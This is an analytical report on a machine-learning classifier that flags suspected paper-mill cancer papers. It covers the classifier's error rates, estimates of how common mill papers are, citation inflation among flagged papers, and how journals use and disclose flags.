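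Enforcement has increased. Wiley's closure of 19 Hindawi journals removed some outlets that mills had used heavily, and many publishers now screen manuscripts before review. According to STM (2026), the trade association of academic publishers, its shared screening service checks 200,000 papers a month and intercepts about 1,000 for suspected mill activity. That is about 12,000 a year across all subjects, whereas the classifier flagged 26,457 published papers from a single recent year in cancer research alone. If most of those flags are correct, interception on this scale stops only a minority of mill papers. A mill can also send an intercepted manuscript to a journal that doesn't use the service. However, STM's figures are for 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much screening achieved in 2023.

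AI-written text is the most worrying explanation, because the flag rate could fall while the number of mill papers kept growing. A mill that has a chatbot write each abstract from scratch no longer needs stock sentences, so a classifier trained on those sentences would catch fewer of its papers. The effect on honest authors is harder to predict, since many now use the same tools to polish their English.

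A detector that ignores wording would be less vulnerable to this change. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) used such a rule and flagged 14.9% of 1,000 biomedical papers from 2020 and 16.3% of 1,000 from 2023. These figures do not show a fall, but the 95% margin on the difference is about 3 percentage points, and the researchers selected the papers differently in the two years. A better test would measure the BMJ classifier's sensitivity on mill papers from 2023 and 2024 that experts identified through images or data. If sensitivity has dropped well below 87%, the flattening is at least partly due to the classifier missing more mill papers.

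### Whether leaving out clinical trials inflates the figure

The 9.87% figure doesn't cover clinical trials or reviews, which the team excluded. These may contain fewer mill papers, so excluding them could have raised the figure, but it can't have changed it very much.

Filtering by publication type removed 14% of the PubMed collection, reducing it from 20.2 million to 17.4 million papers. The article does not give the share of cancer papers removed. If it was also 14%, the unfiltered cancer corpus would have contained 2,647,471 × 20.2/17.4, or about 3.07 million papers. Even if the classifier flagged none of the extra 426,000, the flag rate would be 261,245 / 3.07 million = 8.5%. If the filter removed 28% of cancer papers, the rate would be 7.1% on the same assumption. Trials are only some of the papers removed, so restoring them alone would lower the rate by less.

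These calculations also assume that mills never sell trials or reviews, but Scancar and colleagues think mills may well target them. The 9.87% figure applies only to original research articles other than trials, so cancer publications as a whole, and trials that directly inform treatment, need separate estimates.

### Estimates by other methods

GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* attributes the 3% estimate that Scancar and colleagues cite for biology and medicine to Adam Day of Clear Skies. Day put the share at up to 2% for all scientific works published in 2022, and thought it might be much higher than 3% in some subfields, such as cancer.

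Day's estimate of 3% for biomedicine is hard to reconcile with the cancer flag rate for the same year, 2022, which was about 16%. With the external validation figures, that flag rate implies a prevalence of 17.5%. The cancer corpus is about 15% of the 17.4 million papers, so cancer alone would contribute about 2.7 percentage points (0.15 × 17.5%), and only 0.4% of other biomedical papers could come from mills. The internal figures would leave about 1% for the rest. The overall cancer figure of 10% fits better, leaving 1.7%, but it isn't specific to 2022. Mills could be heavily concentrated in cancer research, but it seems more likely that the two methods differ in how many papers they count, because mills also sell papers in other parts of medicine.

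Sabel and colleagues corrected their flag rate as in the calculations above. Their rule adds points for a private email address, a hospital affiliation, an author from a country with at least 20 paper-mill retractions, and an institution that publishes little. It subtracts points for other features, such as an institution with a large output. In a test on 400 known fakes and 400 presumed genuine papers, the rule had a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 11.5%. It flagged 16.3% of papers in 2023, so the corrected estimate for that year is (0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 5.8%, or about 107,800 biomedical papers a year.

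The variance formula gives an interval of roughly 1% to 10%, so this result is consistent with almost all of the estimates for cancer. The result may also be too high, because the controls came from 2000 and 2010, when a smaller share of genuine papers came from China, India and the other countries that earn a point. The rule will wrongly flag more genuine papers now than it did in that test. It also uses country as an input, so it can't independently support the BMJ classifier's finding about China.

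Other figures cover papers submitted to journals rather than published papers. GIJN cites an analysis of 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers, in which the share of suspect papers ranged from 2% to 46% depending on the journal. Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature* explains that the share is around 2% at most journals and much higher at some, so the middle of that range is not typical. Wiley's tool flags up to one submission in seven.

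Submission figures can overstate the share of mill papers in print, because journals reject many of the manuscripts and mills may send the same one to several journals. Suppose 5 of every 100 manuscripts come from mills, and each of those goes to four journals while each genuine manuscript goes to one. Journals would receive 20 mill submissions and 95 genuine ones, so mills would account for 17% of submissions but 5% of manuscripts.

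Image surveys count papers with a visible fault, whoever produced them. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, inspected 20,621 papers from 1995 to 2014 that contained the term "Western blot". They found that 3.8% used the same image, or part of it, to represent different experiments. The share ranged from 0.3% in *Journal of Cell Biology*, which checks images before publication, to 12.4% in *International Journal of Oncology*. Of the faulty papers, 29% repeated an image without moving or altering it, the kind of duplication most likely to be an honest mistake. The 3.8% may include such mistakes and excludes mill papers with no reused image, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of mill papers.

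Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) found far more problematic papers in one narrow field. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, they examined 608 studies of treatments for early brain injury after a type of bleeding around the brain. They judged 243 (40%) to be problematic, nearly all because of images. In 133 papers, images overlapped with those in a different paper, which is more consistent with mass production than with a mix-up within one laboratory. The field is not a random sample of medicine, because the researchers had set out to review the treatments and began counting faults after an implausible number of the treatments appeared to work. Still, their result shows that problematic papers can make up a large share of a small field, so a flag rate of 36% or even 67% for part of the literature is not absurd in itself.

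*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (PNAS, 2025), by Richardson, Hong and colleagues, including Byrne, provides the broadest comparison. The team combined experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers from all fields, which counts only papers that somebody has already noticed. The annual number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years. The flag rate in cancer research grew more slowly, from about 1% to 15% in roughly two decades, or one doubling every five years. The two measures need not match, because the experts' lists also grow when more people search for fakes. Richardson and colleagues warn that changes in detection effort could produce a false trend.

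They also traced clusters of papers that shared images, 2,213 papers in total. Papers in the same cluster tended to appear around the same time and with the same publishers, as they would if a mill placed them in batches. Only 34% of the 2,213 had been retracted, so counting retractions would miss most of them even though their faults are public.

The same team estimates that the total number of mill papers may be 100 times the number identified, based on a statistical model of how quickly suspicious papers are found, the New York Times (2025) reports. For the 32,786 papers, that would be about 3.3 million. Scancar and colleagues cite more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years, about an eighth as many. Estimates for all of science therefore differ by more than the corrected figures for cancer do.

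## Citations and readership of flagged papers

A high flag rate for a country, a cancer type or a publisher may reflect the subject or style of its papers as well as paper-mill origin. Citations and readership offer a different check because they accumulate after publication and the classifier has no access to them. Barnett and colleagues used them in a follow-up study, posted on bioRxiv as a preprint in May 2026 and published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October. They ran the classifier on 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals, published between 2012 and 2023. It flagged 4,085 (12.3%).

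According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, but had fewer readers and online accesses. They mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers. 许 adds that the citation gap was widest in the first years after publication and then narrowed. The classifier flagged papers in every one of the 20 journals except *Nature Cancer*. Barnett told the newspaper that this contradicts an earlier assumption that mills publish only in journals with low impact factors.

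According to Barnett, customers of a mill buy citations along with the paper, and the mill supplies them by citing its earlier papers. Early citations would be the most valuable, because a journal's impact factor for a given year counts citations to papers from the previous two years. QUT's *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026) refers to "likely manipulation". A headline in Nature's newsletter, *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, calls the flagged papers fake without qualification.

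### How much the flagged papers raise journals' citation rates

The team measured the effect on journals with a two-year citation rate, which it designed to show how suspect citations affect impact factors. 许 reports that flagged papers may have inflated this rate by 10% to 21% a year at the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. The same article gives a figure of 57% for that journal and *Molecular Cancer*, but describes it in two ways. In one sentence, flagged papers account for more than half of the citations some journals receive, which could mean that the journals' own flagged papers attract those citations. In the next, 57% of the two journals' citations come from flagged papers, which suggests that flagged papers elsewhere cite the journals.

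The first reading fits the inflation figures better. If 57% of all citations came from flagged papers, removing them would cut the citation rate by more than half, so the inflation would be 133% (1/0.43 − 1) rather than 10% to 21%. The second reading could still be right if the 57% covers only some citations, such as those from the 20 journals in the study.

On the first reading, the two figures together indicate how many of the journal's papers the classifier flagged. The following calculation is not in the study. It assumes that the 57% applies to the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* alone and to the same two-year window, and that the team measured inflation by comparing the rate for all papers with the rate for unflagged ones. Take 100 papers and let the average unflagged paper have one unit of citations:

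total citations with 21% inflation = 121

citations to flagged papers = 57% of 121 ≈ 69

citations to unflagged papers = 121 − 69 = 52, so 52 papers are unflagged and 48 are flagged

citations per flagged paper = 69 / 48 ≈ 1.44

With 10% inflation, the same steps give 53 flagged papers and 1.19 units each. About half of the journal's papers would be flagged, and they would receive 19% to 44% more citations than its other papers, compared with the 50% to 100% reported for the whole set. If the assumptions hold, part of the overall gap may exist because flagged papers are concentrated in journals where all papers attract many citations.

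BioMed Central, part of Springer Nature, publishes both journals. Its publishing director, Selene Carey, said that staff were reviewing the findings and declined to comment on whether suspect papers had inflated the impact factors. In 2025, Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, stopped counting citations to and from retracted articles, as *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* explains. Citations to and from a flagged paper still count if it has not been retracted.

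### Why citations bear on the classifier's accuracy

If the classifier flagged papers at random, flagged and unflagged papers would on average have the same number of citations and readers. A gap of 50% or more among thousands of papers is too large for chance, so the classifier must be picking out a group that differs from the rest. The gap doesn't show whether that group consists of mill papers.

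The flagged papers' higher citation rate is more surprising given the training data. Many of the controls came from elite journals or were among Taiwan's most cited papers. If the model learned anything about citations indirectly, from how influential papers are written, it should have become less likely to flag highly cited papers.

The same argument weakens the readership result. Papers in elite journals also attract many readers, so a model trained to clear abstracts that resemble them might flag less widely read papers, whether or not they came from a paper mill. The combination of many citations and few readers is still unusual, because papers with more citations should also have more readers.

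Honest authors can contribute to this combination by citing papers they have not opened. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 462 of 515 retracted papers on tumours of the brain and spinal cord were cited after retraction, and 182 were cited more after it than before. Some citing authors may have been criticising the paper, but many probably copied the reference from elsewhere without seeing the retraction notice. Copying could keep adding citations to a mill paper that already has some, but it would not explain why flagged papers start with an advantage.

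### Other explanations for the gap

Fashionable topics could produce extra citations without any manipulation, but they would have to boom and then fade to match the observed pattern. They should also attract more readers, and flagged papers had fewer. Suppose each new paper cites ten papers on its topic from the previous year. If the topic's output is constant, last year's papers receive ten citations each on average. If output grows by 50% a year, they receive 15, and if it doubles, they receive 20. These invented figures match the reported gap exactly. But steady growth of 50% a year would widen the gap as papers age, to 2.25 times the normal number of citations in the second year, whereas the observed gap narrows.

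Similar subject matter is a better explanation for flagged papers citing one another. If flagged and unflagged papers chose their references in the same way, flagged papers would receive about 22% of the citations within the set, even at double the usual citation rate:

(2 × 0.123) / (2 × 0.123 + 0.877) = 0.22

"Mostly" implies more than half, so the flagged papers clearly cite each other disproportionately. However, papers about microRNAs naturally cite other papers about microRNAs, and the classifier may flag many of them. Mills could also produce this pattern if they reuse reference lists along with template text. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Barnett and Byrne describe a search for such shared features in the references and discussion sections of high-impact cancer papers.

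National citation habits are harder to rule out. China accounts for 68% of the flags in the whole cancer corpus, and probably for a large share of the 4,085. If Chinese researchers cite compatriots more than other researchers do, and China's output is growing, Chinese papers will gain citations and often cite one another. Their readership could also look low if the services that count readers and accesses miss many people in China. This explanation could therefore account for every main finding even if none of the flagged papers came from a mill, but the published figures don't show that these habits are strong enough.

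The study's design partly addresses this problem, because all 20 journals cover molecular oncology and have high impact factors. Flagged papers were therefore not compared with, say, population studies in minor journals. 许 mentions no adjustment for topic or country within that field. Rediff says flagged papers cluster in *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* and *Molecular Cancer*. Both are open-access journals, which should raise their online accesses, so this clustering probably doesn't explain the low readership.

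The most informative comparison would be between flagged and unflagged papers by Chinese teams on the same type of molecule, in the same journal and year. Matching papers this closely could still remove some of the real effect. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) found that problematic papers concentrate in particular topics, institutions and journals. If nearly all papers on a narrow topic come from mills, a comparison within that topic would include few genuine papers. It would also help to count only citations from unflagged papers by authors outside China. If the flagged papers' citation advantage disappeared in that count, it must come from other flagged papers or from researchers in China, and comparing those two sources would show which contributes more.

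### Citation patterns among papers identified by other means

Aquarius told 许 that investigators had suspected for years that mills inflate citations. Some of the evidence does not depend on a text classifier. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) started from adverts on more than 200 social media channels, which offered authorship of over 4,000 titles or topics. It matched these with the proceedings of conferences run by IEEE, an engineering association, and found 2,062 published papers. They made up as much as 23.5% of the papers at a single conference and also showed signs of citation manipulation. An advert is much more direct evidence of a mill than an abstract is, so the study makes Barnett's explanation more credible, although engineering conferences may work differently from cancer journals.

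*Beyond Retractions* (2026) examined 120 publications from one suspect network of authors and found a median of 41 citations, with only five uncited. It describes this as unusual for citations that arise naturally. However, the set includes review articles, which tend to attract many citations.

In a much larger study, *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* tested whether citation links to retracted papers still predict retraction within a single journal. It followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026, during which publishers retracted 4,323 of them. Papers that had been cited by a retracted paper had 6.8 times the odds of retraction, or 3.8 times the odds when compared with papers from the same journal and year. Within a journal and year, papers that had cited a retracted paper had 3.0 times the odds of retraction for any reason and 3.4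 times the odds of retraction for paper-mill reasons.

Journals therefore explain much of the clustering, but not all. Subject matter could explain some of the rest, because a journal may cover many topics. Investigators may also follow references from one retracted paper to the next, which would make retractions cluster even if the citations were legitimate. The study supports the idea that problematic papers are linked through citations, but it does not measure how many citations mills arrange.

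### Day's objection and Barnett's reply

Adam Day objected in response to this study that the classifier produces false positives, and 许 writes that it is still unclear whether they affected the results. The objection is fair, though Day has a commercial interest through Clear Skies, which develops tools to spot fake papers, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*.

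Barnett's reply, that false positives would not change the overall trends in so large a sample, holds if the errors are random, meaning that wrongly flagged papers have the same average citations as other genuine papers, and missed mill papers the same as other mill papers. Let *v* be the positive predictive value, *w* the share of unflagged papers that come from mills, *M* the average citations of a mill paper and *G* those of a genuine paper. Then:

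average for flagged papers = *vM* + (1 − *v*)*G*

average for unflagged papers = *wM* + (1 − *w*)*G*

observed difference = (*v* − *w*) × (*M* − *G*)

If mill papers are more common among flagged papers than unflagged ones, *v* − *w* lies between 0 and 1, so random errors shrink the difference in citations but cannot create or reverse one. The next table gives the true ratio of citations, *M*/*G*, needed to produce the reported gap, assuming 2% of unflagged papers come from mills.

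| Positive predictive value (assumed) | True ratio if flagged papers have 1.5 times the citations | True ratio if they have 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.2 |

If half the flags were wrong at random, mill papers would have to attract two to three times as many citations as genuine ones, and the study would understate the gap. Studying 400,000 papers instead of 4,000 would do little to correct this, because half the flags would still be wrong.

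Errors that depend on topic or country are different, because they can create a gap where none exists. Imagine 10,000 genuine papers and no mill papers at all. Of these, 1,500 concern a fashionable topic and average 40 citations, while the other 8,500 average 20. The classifier flags 60% of the first group and 4% of the second:

flagged papers = 900 + 340 = 1,240 (12.4%)

average for flagged papers = (900 × 40 + 340 × 20) / 1,240 = 34.5

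average for unflagged papers = (600 × 40 + 8,160 × 20) / 8,760 = 21.4

Flagged papers would have 61% more citations, well within the reported range, even though every flag was wrong. A larger sample would make this false result more precise without correcting it.

The example is deliberately extreme. At the false-positive rates measured in the two validation tests, at most about 290 to 1,450 of the 4,085 flags would be wrong, or 7% to 35%. Suppose the wrongly flagged papers had twice the citations of unflagged papers, and correctly flagged papers had no advantage. Flagged papers overall would then have 7% to 35% more citations than unflagged papers, less than the reported 50%. A 50% gap would require half the flags to be wrong, and a 100% gap would require all of them to be wrong. If the classifier catches 87% of mill papers, half the flags would be wrong at a false-positive rate of about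 6.6%. That rate is possible if the classifier often mistakes Chinese scientific writing for mill text.

False positives alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but topic and country can also affect the citations of correctly flagged papers. A mill's papers on a fashionable molecule may be cited as often as any other papers on that molecule, without the mill arranging any of the citations. The flags could then be largely correct even if the claim of manipulation is wrong. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a large citation gap alone what share of the flags are correct.

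## What a flag says about a single paper

If a reader knows nothing else about a flagged paper, the chance that it came from a mill is the classifier's positive predictive value. In their article's discussion, Scancar and colleagues estimate that this value would be about 0.7 if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, so around 30% of flags would be wrong. Their estimate is based on the less favourable of two validation tests, and the other test gives 0.92.

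### Where the figure of 0.7 comes from

There are two ways to work out what share of all papers both come from mills and carry a flag. One is to start with the mill papers and take the share that the classifier flags. The other is to start with the flagged papers and take the share that come from mills. Both must give the same answer:

prevalence × sensitivity = flag rate × positive predictive value

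Dividing by the flag rate gives Bayes' rule, a shorter form of the earlier formula for the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = prevalence × sensitivity / flag rate

At a prevalence of 10%, the internal validation figures give:

correct flags = 0.10 × 0.866 = 0.0866

false flags = 0.90 × 0.0436 = 0.0393

flag rate = 0.0866 + 0.0393 = 0.1259

positive predictive value = 0.0866 / 0.1259 = 0.69

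With the external figures, correct flags make up 0.0872 of all papers and false flags 0.0078, so the positive predictive value is 0.92. Scancar and colleagues say only that they used "the observed model performance", but they must have used the internal specificity. Pooling the results of both tests would have given 0.89.

Their choice is more cautious, but it doesn't fit the screening result. If 10% of the corpus came from mills and the internal figures held, the classifier would have flagged 12.6% of the papers, or about 333,000. It flagged 9.87%, which is 72,000 fewer papers. Correcting that rate for classifier errors gives a prevalence of 6.7% with the internal figures and 10.4% with the external ones. The next table, which is not in the article, applies Bayes' rule to both sets of figures.

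| | Internal figures | External figures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value at 10% prevalence | 69% | 92% |
| Flag rate expected at 10% prevalence | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| Prevalence that fits the observed 9.87% | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Positive predictive value at that prevalence | 59% | 92% |
| False flags among the 261,245 | 108,000 | 21,000 |

The 59% is very uncertain because it depends on 12 false positives among 275 controls. The 95% interval for that false-positive rate is 2.5% to 7.5%, and the positive predictive value falls from 77% to 27% over this range if sensitivity stays the same. The same calculation for the external figures gives 88% to 95%, if the external controls are typical of genuine cancer research.

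These are averages over the whole corpus, and the share of correct flags must vary between groups. The next estimates use each group's own flag rate, a sensitivity of 87%, and several assumed false-positive rates.

| First author's country | False-positive rate (assumed) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1% | 98% |
| China | 11% | 79% |
| China | 20% | 57% |
| All other countries | 1% | 75% |
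| All other countries | 2% | 50% |
| All other countries | 3% | 23% |

Even if the false-positive rate were 1% everywhere, a quarter of the flags outside China would be wrong, because mill papers would be much rarer there. The classifier flags about 2% of American papers. Based on the external figures, which are the most favourable test result available, between 42% and 66% of those flags are correct, depending on how the 2% was rounded, so a flag on an American paper is about as likely to be wrong as right.

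### Why 9% is not the false-positive rate

In the internal validation, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of the 275 control papers, or 4.4%. The 9% error rate implied by its 91% accuracy is higher because it also includes paper-mill papers that the classifier missed, which made up 37 of the 49 errors.

If the false-positive rate were 9%, the observed flag rate would imply a prevalence of only 1.1%. Genuine papers would account for roughly 236,000 of the 261,245 flags, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Even if all 83,338 flags on papers from outside China were wrong, 86% of the flags on Chinese papers would have to be wrong too. The screening result does not strictly rule this out, but neither validation test gives any reason to believe it.

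### How much a flag changes the odds

An editor usually knows more about a paper than that the classifier flagged it. A likelihood ratio makes it possible to combine a flag with that other knowledge. It is the share of mill papers that the classifier flags, divided by the share of genuine papers that it flags:

internal validation: 0.866 / 0.0436 ≈ 20

external validation: 0.872 / 0.0087 ≈ 100

Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

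odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

For example, a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, because one paper comes from a mill for every three that do not.

Sampling error alone leaves a wide range for both likelihood ratios. The 95% interval is 11 to 35 for the internal ratio and 69 to 146 for the external ratio. The usual method calculates the margin on a logarithmic scale. For the internal ratio, the margin is 1.96 × √(1/239 − 1/276 + 1/12 − 1/275) = 0.56, so the ends of the interval are 20 divided by about 1.74 and 20 multiplied by about 1.74.

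The choice of controls can change a likelihood ratio even more than sampling error does. Sabel and colleagues tested a simple rule based on authors' email addresses and hospital affiliations. It flagged 85% of known fakes, 1% of presumed genuine papers from 2000, and 8% of those from 2010. The rule's likelihood ratio is therefore 85 with the older controls and 11 with the newer ones.

The chance that a flagged paper came from a mill depends heavily on how common mill papers are among papers like it. Suppose that mills produce 0.5% of papers like a hypothetical Swedish population study of cancer survival, and 25% of papers like a hypothetical Chinese laboratory study of a microRNA in gastric cancer.

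| | Swedish population study | Chinese microRNA study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mill origin before the flag (assumed) | 0.5% (odds of 1 to 199) | 25% (1 to 3) |
| After a flag, with a likelihood ratio of 20 | 9% (20 to 199) | 87% (20 to 3) |
| After a flag, with a likelihood ratio of 100 | 33% (100 to 199) | 97% (100 to 3) |

For the Swedish study, the ratio of 100 is better supported, because the external controls included random papers from Swedish institutions. A flag would make a mill origin far more likely, but the paper would still probably be genuine. The ratio might be lower than 100, since Scancar and colleagues found that the classifier misses mill papers in epidemiology somewhat more often than other mill papers.

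The 25% for the Chinese study is harder to justify from independent evidence. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* counts 71,896 papers that mention individual microRNAs. Publishers had retracted 994 of them (1.4%) over links to paper mills, and PubPeer users had commented on 9.7%. The 1.4% excludes mill papers that publishers have not retracted, and the 9.7% includes papers criticized for reasons unrelated to mills. Both figures cover all countries, so the rate for Chinese papers alone could be 25%, but neither figure establishes that.

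The likelihood ratio for the Chinese study is a bigger problem, because neither test measured how often the classifier flags ordinary genuine papers of this kind. If it flags 11% of them, the rate conjectured for the Taiwanese and Chinese controls, the ratio is 0.87 / 0.11 ≈ 8 and a flagged paper has a 73% chance of coming from a mill. That chance falls to 59% if the false-positive rate is 20%, and to 37% if it is 50%. The classifier's flags may therefore be weakest as evidence in the field where mills are most common.

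The ratios of 20 and 100 come from comparing mostly Chinese, mostly molecular cases with very different controls, so they partly reflect country and topic. An editor who starts with high odds because a paper is a Chinese microRNA study, and then multiplies those odds by 20 or 100, counts country and topic twice. The correct ratio would compare mill papers with genuine papers within that group. If the classifier recognised only the topic, that ratio would be 1 and the flag would add no information.

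A paper's date is a useful starting point that treats all authors alike. GIJN, using the Retraction Watch database, reports that the earliest retracted paper suspected of coming from a mill was published in 2004. A flag on a paper from 2001 is therefore much more likely to be an error, or to mark genuine work that mills later copied, than to identify a mill product. If we assume a 0.1% chance that such a paper came from a mill, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises that chance to only about 9%.

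### Using an author's country as a starting point

A paper's country of origin helps predict whether it came from a mill. If the corrected estimates are even roughly right, mills produce a much larger share of cancer papers from China than of those from other countries. An editor who ignored this would then, on average, miss more mill papers or spend more time checking genuine papers from countries where mills have few customers.

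But the information concerns a country's papers as a whole, and an honest author in China did not cause the suspicion and cannot remove it. Suppose the false-positive rate for Chinese papers is 11%. On the figures above, 79% of the flags on Chinese papers would then be correct, but the other 21% would still be about 37,000 genuine papers. If journals demanded less evidence to reject a flagged paper from China than one from Sweden, they would penalize honest researchers for what other people in their country had done.

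Such a policy could also reinforce itself. More scrutiny of Chinese papers would lead to more retractions of them, which would supply more Chinese cases for the next version of the classifier and appear to justify still more scrutiny. Mills also sell to customers in many countries, and could avoid scrutiny by listing an author from an unsuspected country first.

Facts about the manuscript are a fairer basis for suspicion than nationality and can be more informative. According to Chemistry World, around half of duplicate submissions (manuscripts sent to more than one journal) come from mills, which gives starting odds of 1 to 1. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the chance that such a manuscript came from a mill to 95%, provided the classifier flags honest duplicate submissions no more often than other honest papers. Country can still be useful in research on where mills find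 their customers, because that research is not used to decide what happens to any one author.

### What the absence of a flag means

A missing flag lowers the odds of mill origin by less than a flag raises them. The likelihood ratio for an unflagged paper is the share of mill papers that the classifier misses, divided by the share of genuine papers that it clears:

internal validation: 0.134 / 0.956 = 0.14

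external validation: 0.128 / 0.991 = 0.13

The odds therefore fall to between an eighth and a seventh of what they were. The chance drops from 25% to about 4% for the Chinese microRNA study, and to below 0.1% for the Swedish study. Across the corpus, about 1.0% of unflagged papers would come from mills based on the internal figures, or 1.5% based on the external ones. With nearly 2.4 million unflagged papers, that would be 24,000 to 35,000 mill papers.

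These figures are based on the classifier catching 87% of mill papers, but it may catch far fewer of those unlike its training examples. If it caught only 40% of papers from a new kind of mill, a paper with a 25% chance of coming from such a mill would still have a 17% chance after going unflagged. This is a particular concern for recent papers. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the problem, describes mills that once employed people with PhDs to prepare articles and now have AI write them. It also describes mills using open datasets to fabricate articles, which may not resemble the older gene studies.

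An unflagged paper can still be untrustworthy in other respects. The classifier can't detect invented data if the researcher worked alone and wrote an original abstract.

### What a flagged paper may be

Scancar and colleagues list five possibilities. For each, the next table adds a way it might arise and evidence that could help identify it, neither of which is in the article.

| What the paper may be | Why the classifier might flag it | What could help to identify it |
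|---|---|---|
| A mill product | The mill reused template sentences | Images or errors shared with papers by unrelated teams |
| Other misconduct | The authors copied or invented material without a mill | Original data and images |
| Genuine work that mills copied | Later mill papers repeat its wording | A publication date earlier than the similar papers |
| Genuine work modelled on mill papers | The authors learned the phrasing from papers they had read | Records showing that they did the experiments |
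| A mistake by the classifier | An ordinary topic or style happens to resemble the training cases | Records of the experiments, and no close match to other papers |

Nobody knows how the incorrect flags divide among the last four possibilities, though finding other misconduct would also be useful to a journal.

Genuine work modelled on mill papers is probably most common in fields where mills are most active. A student who reads 50 microRNA abstracts to learn how to write one may pick up phrases from mill papers without any reason to distrust them. In such a field, the template gradually becomes the normal style, and it gets harder to tell from wording alone whether a paper came from a mill.

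Commentators have struggled to keep these possibilities separate. OncLive's commentary *Concerns escalate with the fundamental integrity of scientific peer reviewed literature* calls the flagged papers in leading journals "paper mill manuscripts", then immediately points out that the model's identification of a manuscript "does not prove this accusation".

### What the score can and cannot add

A flag reduces the classifier's score to yes or no. The likelihood ratios given above are averages over all flagged papers, but a score barely over the threshold is presumably weaker evidence than one near the maximum. An editor might therefore want to use the score itself.

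The score would need calibration before it could be read as the probability that a paper came from a mill, and Scancar and colleagues leave that to future work. Even a score perfectly calibrated on the training mix, which was half cases and half controls, would need adjusting for the prevalence of mill papers in the literature being screened. A score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix, where the prior odds were even, so its likelihood ratio would be 9. At a prevalence of 10%, that ratio would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to even, a 50% chance that the paper came from a mill. At a prevalence of 3%, the chance would be 22%.

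The classifier averages the probabilities for an abstract's sentences, which makes calibration less likely. If five sentences each had a calibrated probability of 0.7 in an evenly divided set, and each added independent evidence, the odds would multiply to (0.7/0.3)⁵ = 69 to 1, or 99%. The classifier would report 0.7. Sentences in one abstract share a topic and an author, so they are far from independent, and the right answer is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.99. A plain average would match it only by chance.

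The final score also doesn't show which sentences raised it. Anyone with access to the model could list the highest-scoring sentences, but that would not explain why they scored highly. In a supplementary file, Scancar and colleagues reproduce the titles and abstracts of three retracted papers that scored highly, which gives readers an idea of what the classifier responds to. An author who wanted to challenge a flag would need an explanation of their own paper's score.

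### How journals use the classifier

The three journals trying out the classifier belong to a major publisher and have built it into their online submission systems. According to QUT, editors can use it to identify suspicious manuscripts before peer review. Scancar and colleagues write that people always make the final decision, after checks with other tools, and that journals reject a manuscript only after serious integrity findings, never because of the flag alone.

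The need for these checks depends on the journal. If the lowest and highest shares of suspect submissions that GIJN cites, 2% and 46%, were the true prevalence, the internal validation figures would give the following results for 1,000 submissions:

| Prevalence among submissions | Mill manuscripts flagged | Genuine manuscripts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 of 20 | 43 of 980 | 29% |
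| 46% | 398 of 460 | 24 of 540 | 94% |

At the first journal, automatic rejection would turn away more than twice as many honest manuscripts as paper-mill ones. At the second, nearly all flags would be correct, but the journal would still reject 24 honest manuscripts. Other journals that automatically reject flagged manuscripts would probably reject them too, because the classifier gives the same text the same score each time. Flags at three journals are therefore no stronger evidence than a flag at one.

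Other screening systems also combine several kinds of evidence. The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024) describes a Wiley service that compares manuscripts with known mill papers and looks for "tortured phrases" (awkward rewordings of scientific terms). The service also checks researchers' identities, unusual publishing behaviour, possible misuse of generative AI, and whether the manuscript suits the journal. Christopher Leonard of Cactus Communications, which sells a similar checker, told Chemistry World that its tool examines 25 elements of a paper. Combining checks can strengthen the evidence only as far as the checks are independent. A text classifier and a tool that measures similarity to known mill papers may both respond to the same sentence, so an editor should not count their flags as two separate findings.

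### Whether authors should know about a flag

The three journals don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't learn which templates to change. If a mill were notified of each flagged manuscript, it could submit a hundred versions with different wording and keep the ones that passed, even without a copy of the model. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* compares mills to a virus that mutates in response to attempts to control it.

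Secrecy also puts honest authors at a disadvantage. Someone who doesn't know about a flag cannot point out that the classifier is wrong, or that a mill copied the paper's wording from the author's earlier work. An editor who has seen the flag may read an ordinary inconsistency as confirmation, and the author will not know why the editor has become so suspicious. The team collected no data during the trial, so there is no record of how often this happens.

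The case for keeping a flag secret is strongest while the flag only prompts a check. Once a journal is considering rejecting a paper for misconduct, the author should see the evidence and have time to answer it. The journal can do this without revealing the flag, because its decision is supposed to rest on other findings, such as a duplicated image or a sequence that matches the wrong gene. If the journal has no such finding to show the author, it has no good grounds for an accusation.

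Journals could also ask for supporting records without revealing which manuscripts the classifier had flagged. Suppose a journal requested the original data for every flagged manuscript and for a random tenth of the others. At a prevalence of 10%, with the internal figures, 1,000 submissions would lead to about 126 requests because of flags and 87 at random. A mill would then learn much less from a request, and honest authors would have less reason to see it as an accusation. The journal could also compare the two groups to estimate the classifier's error rates in actual use. However, this would mean extra work for editors and many honest authors.

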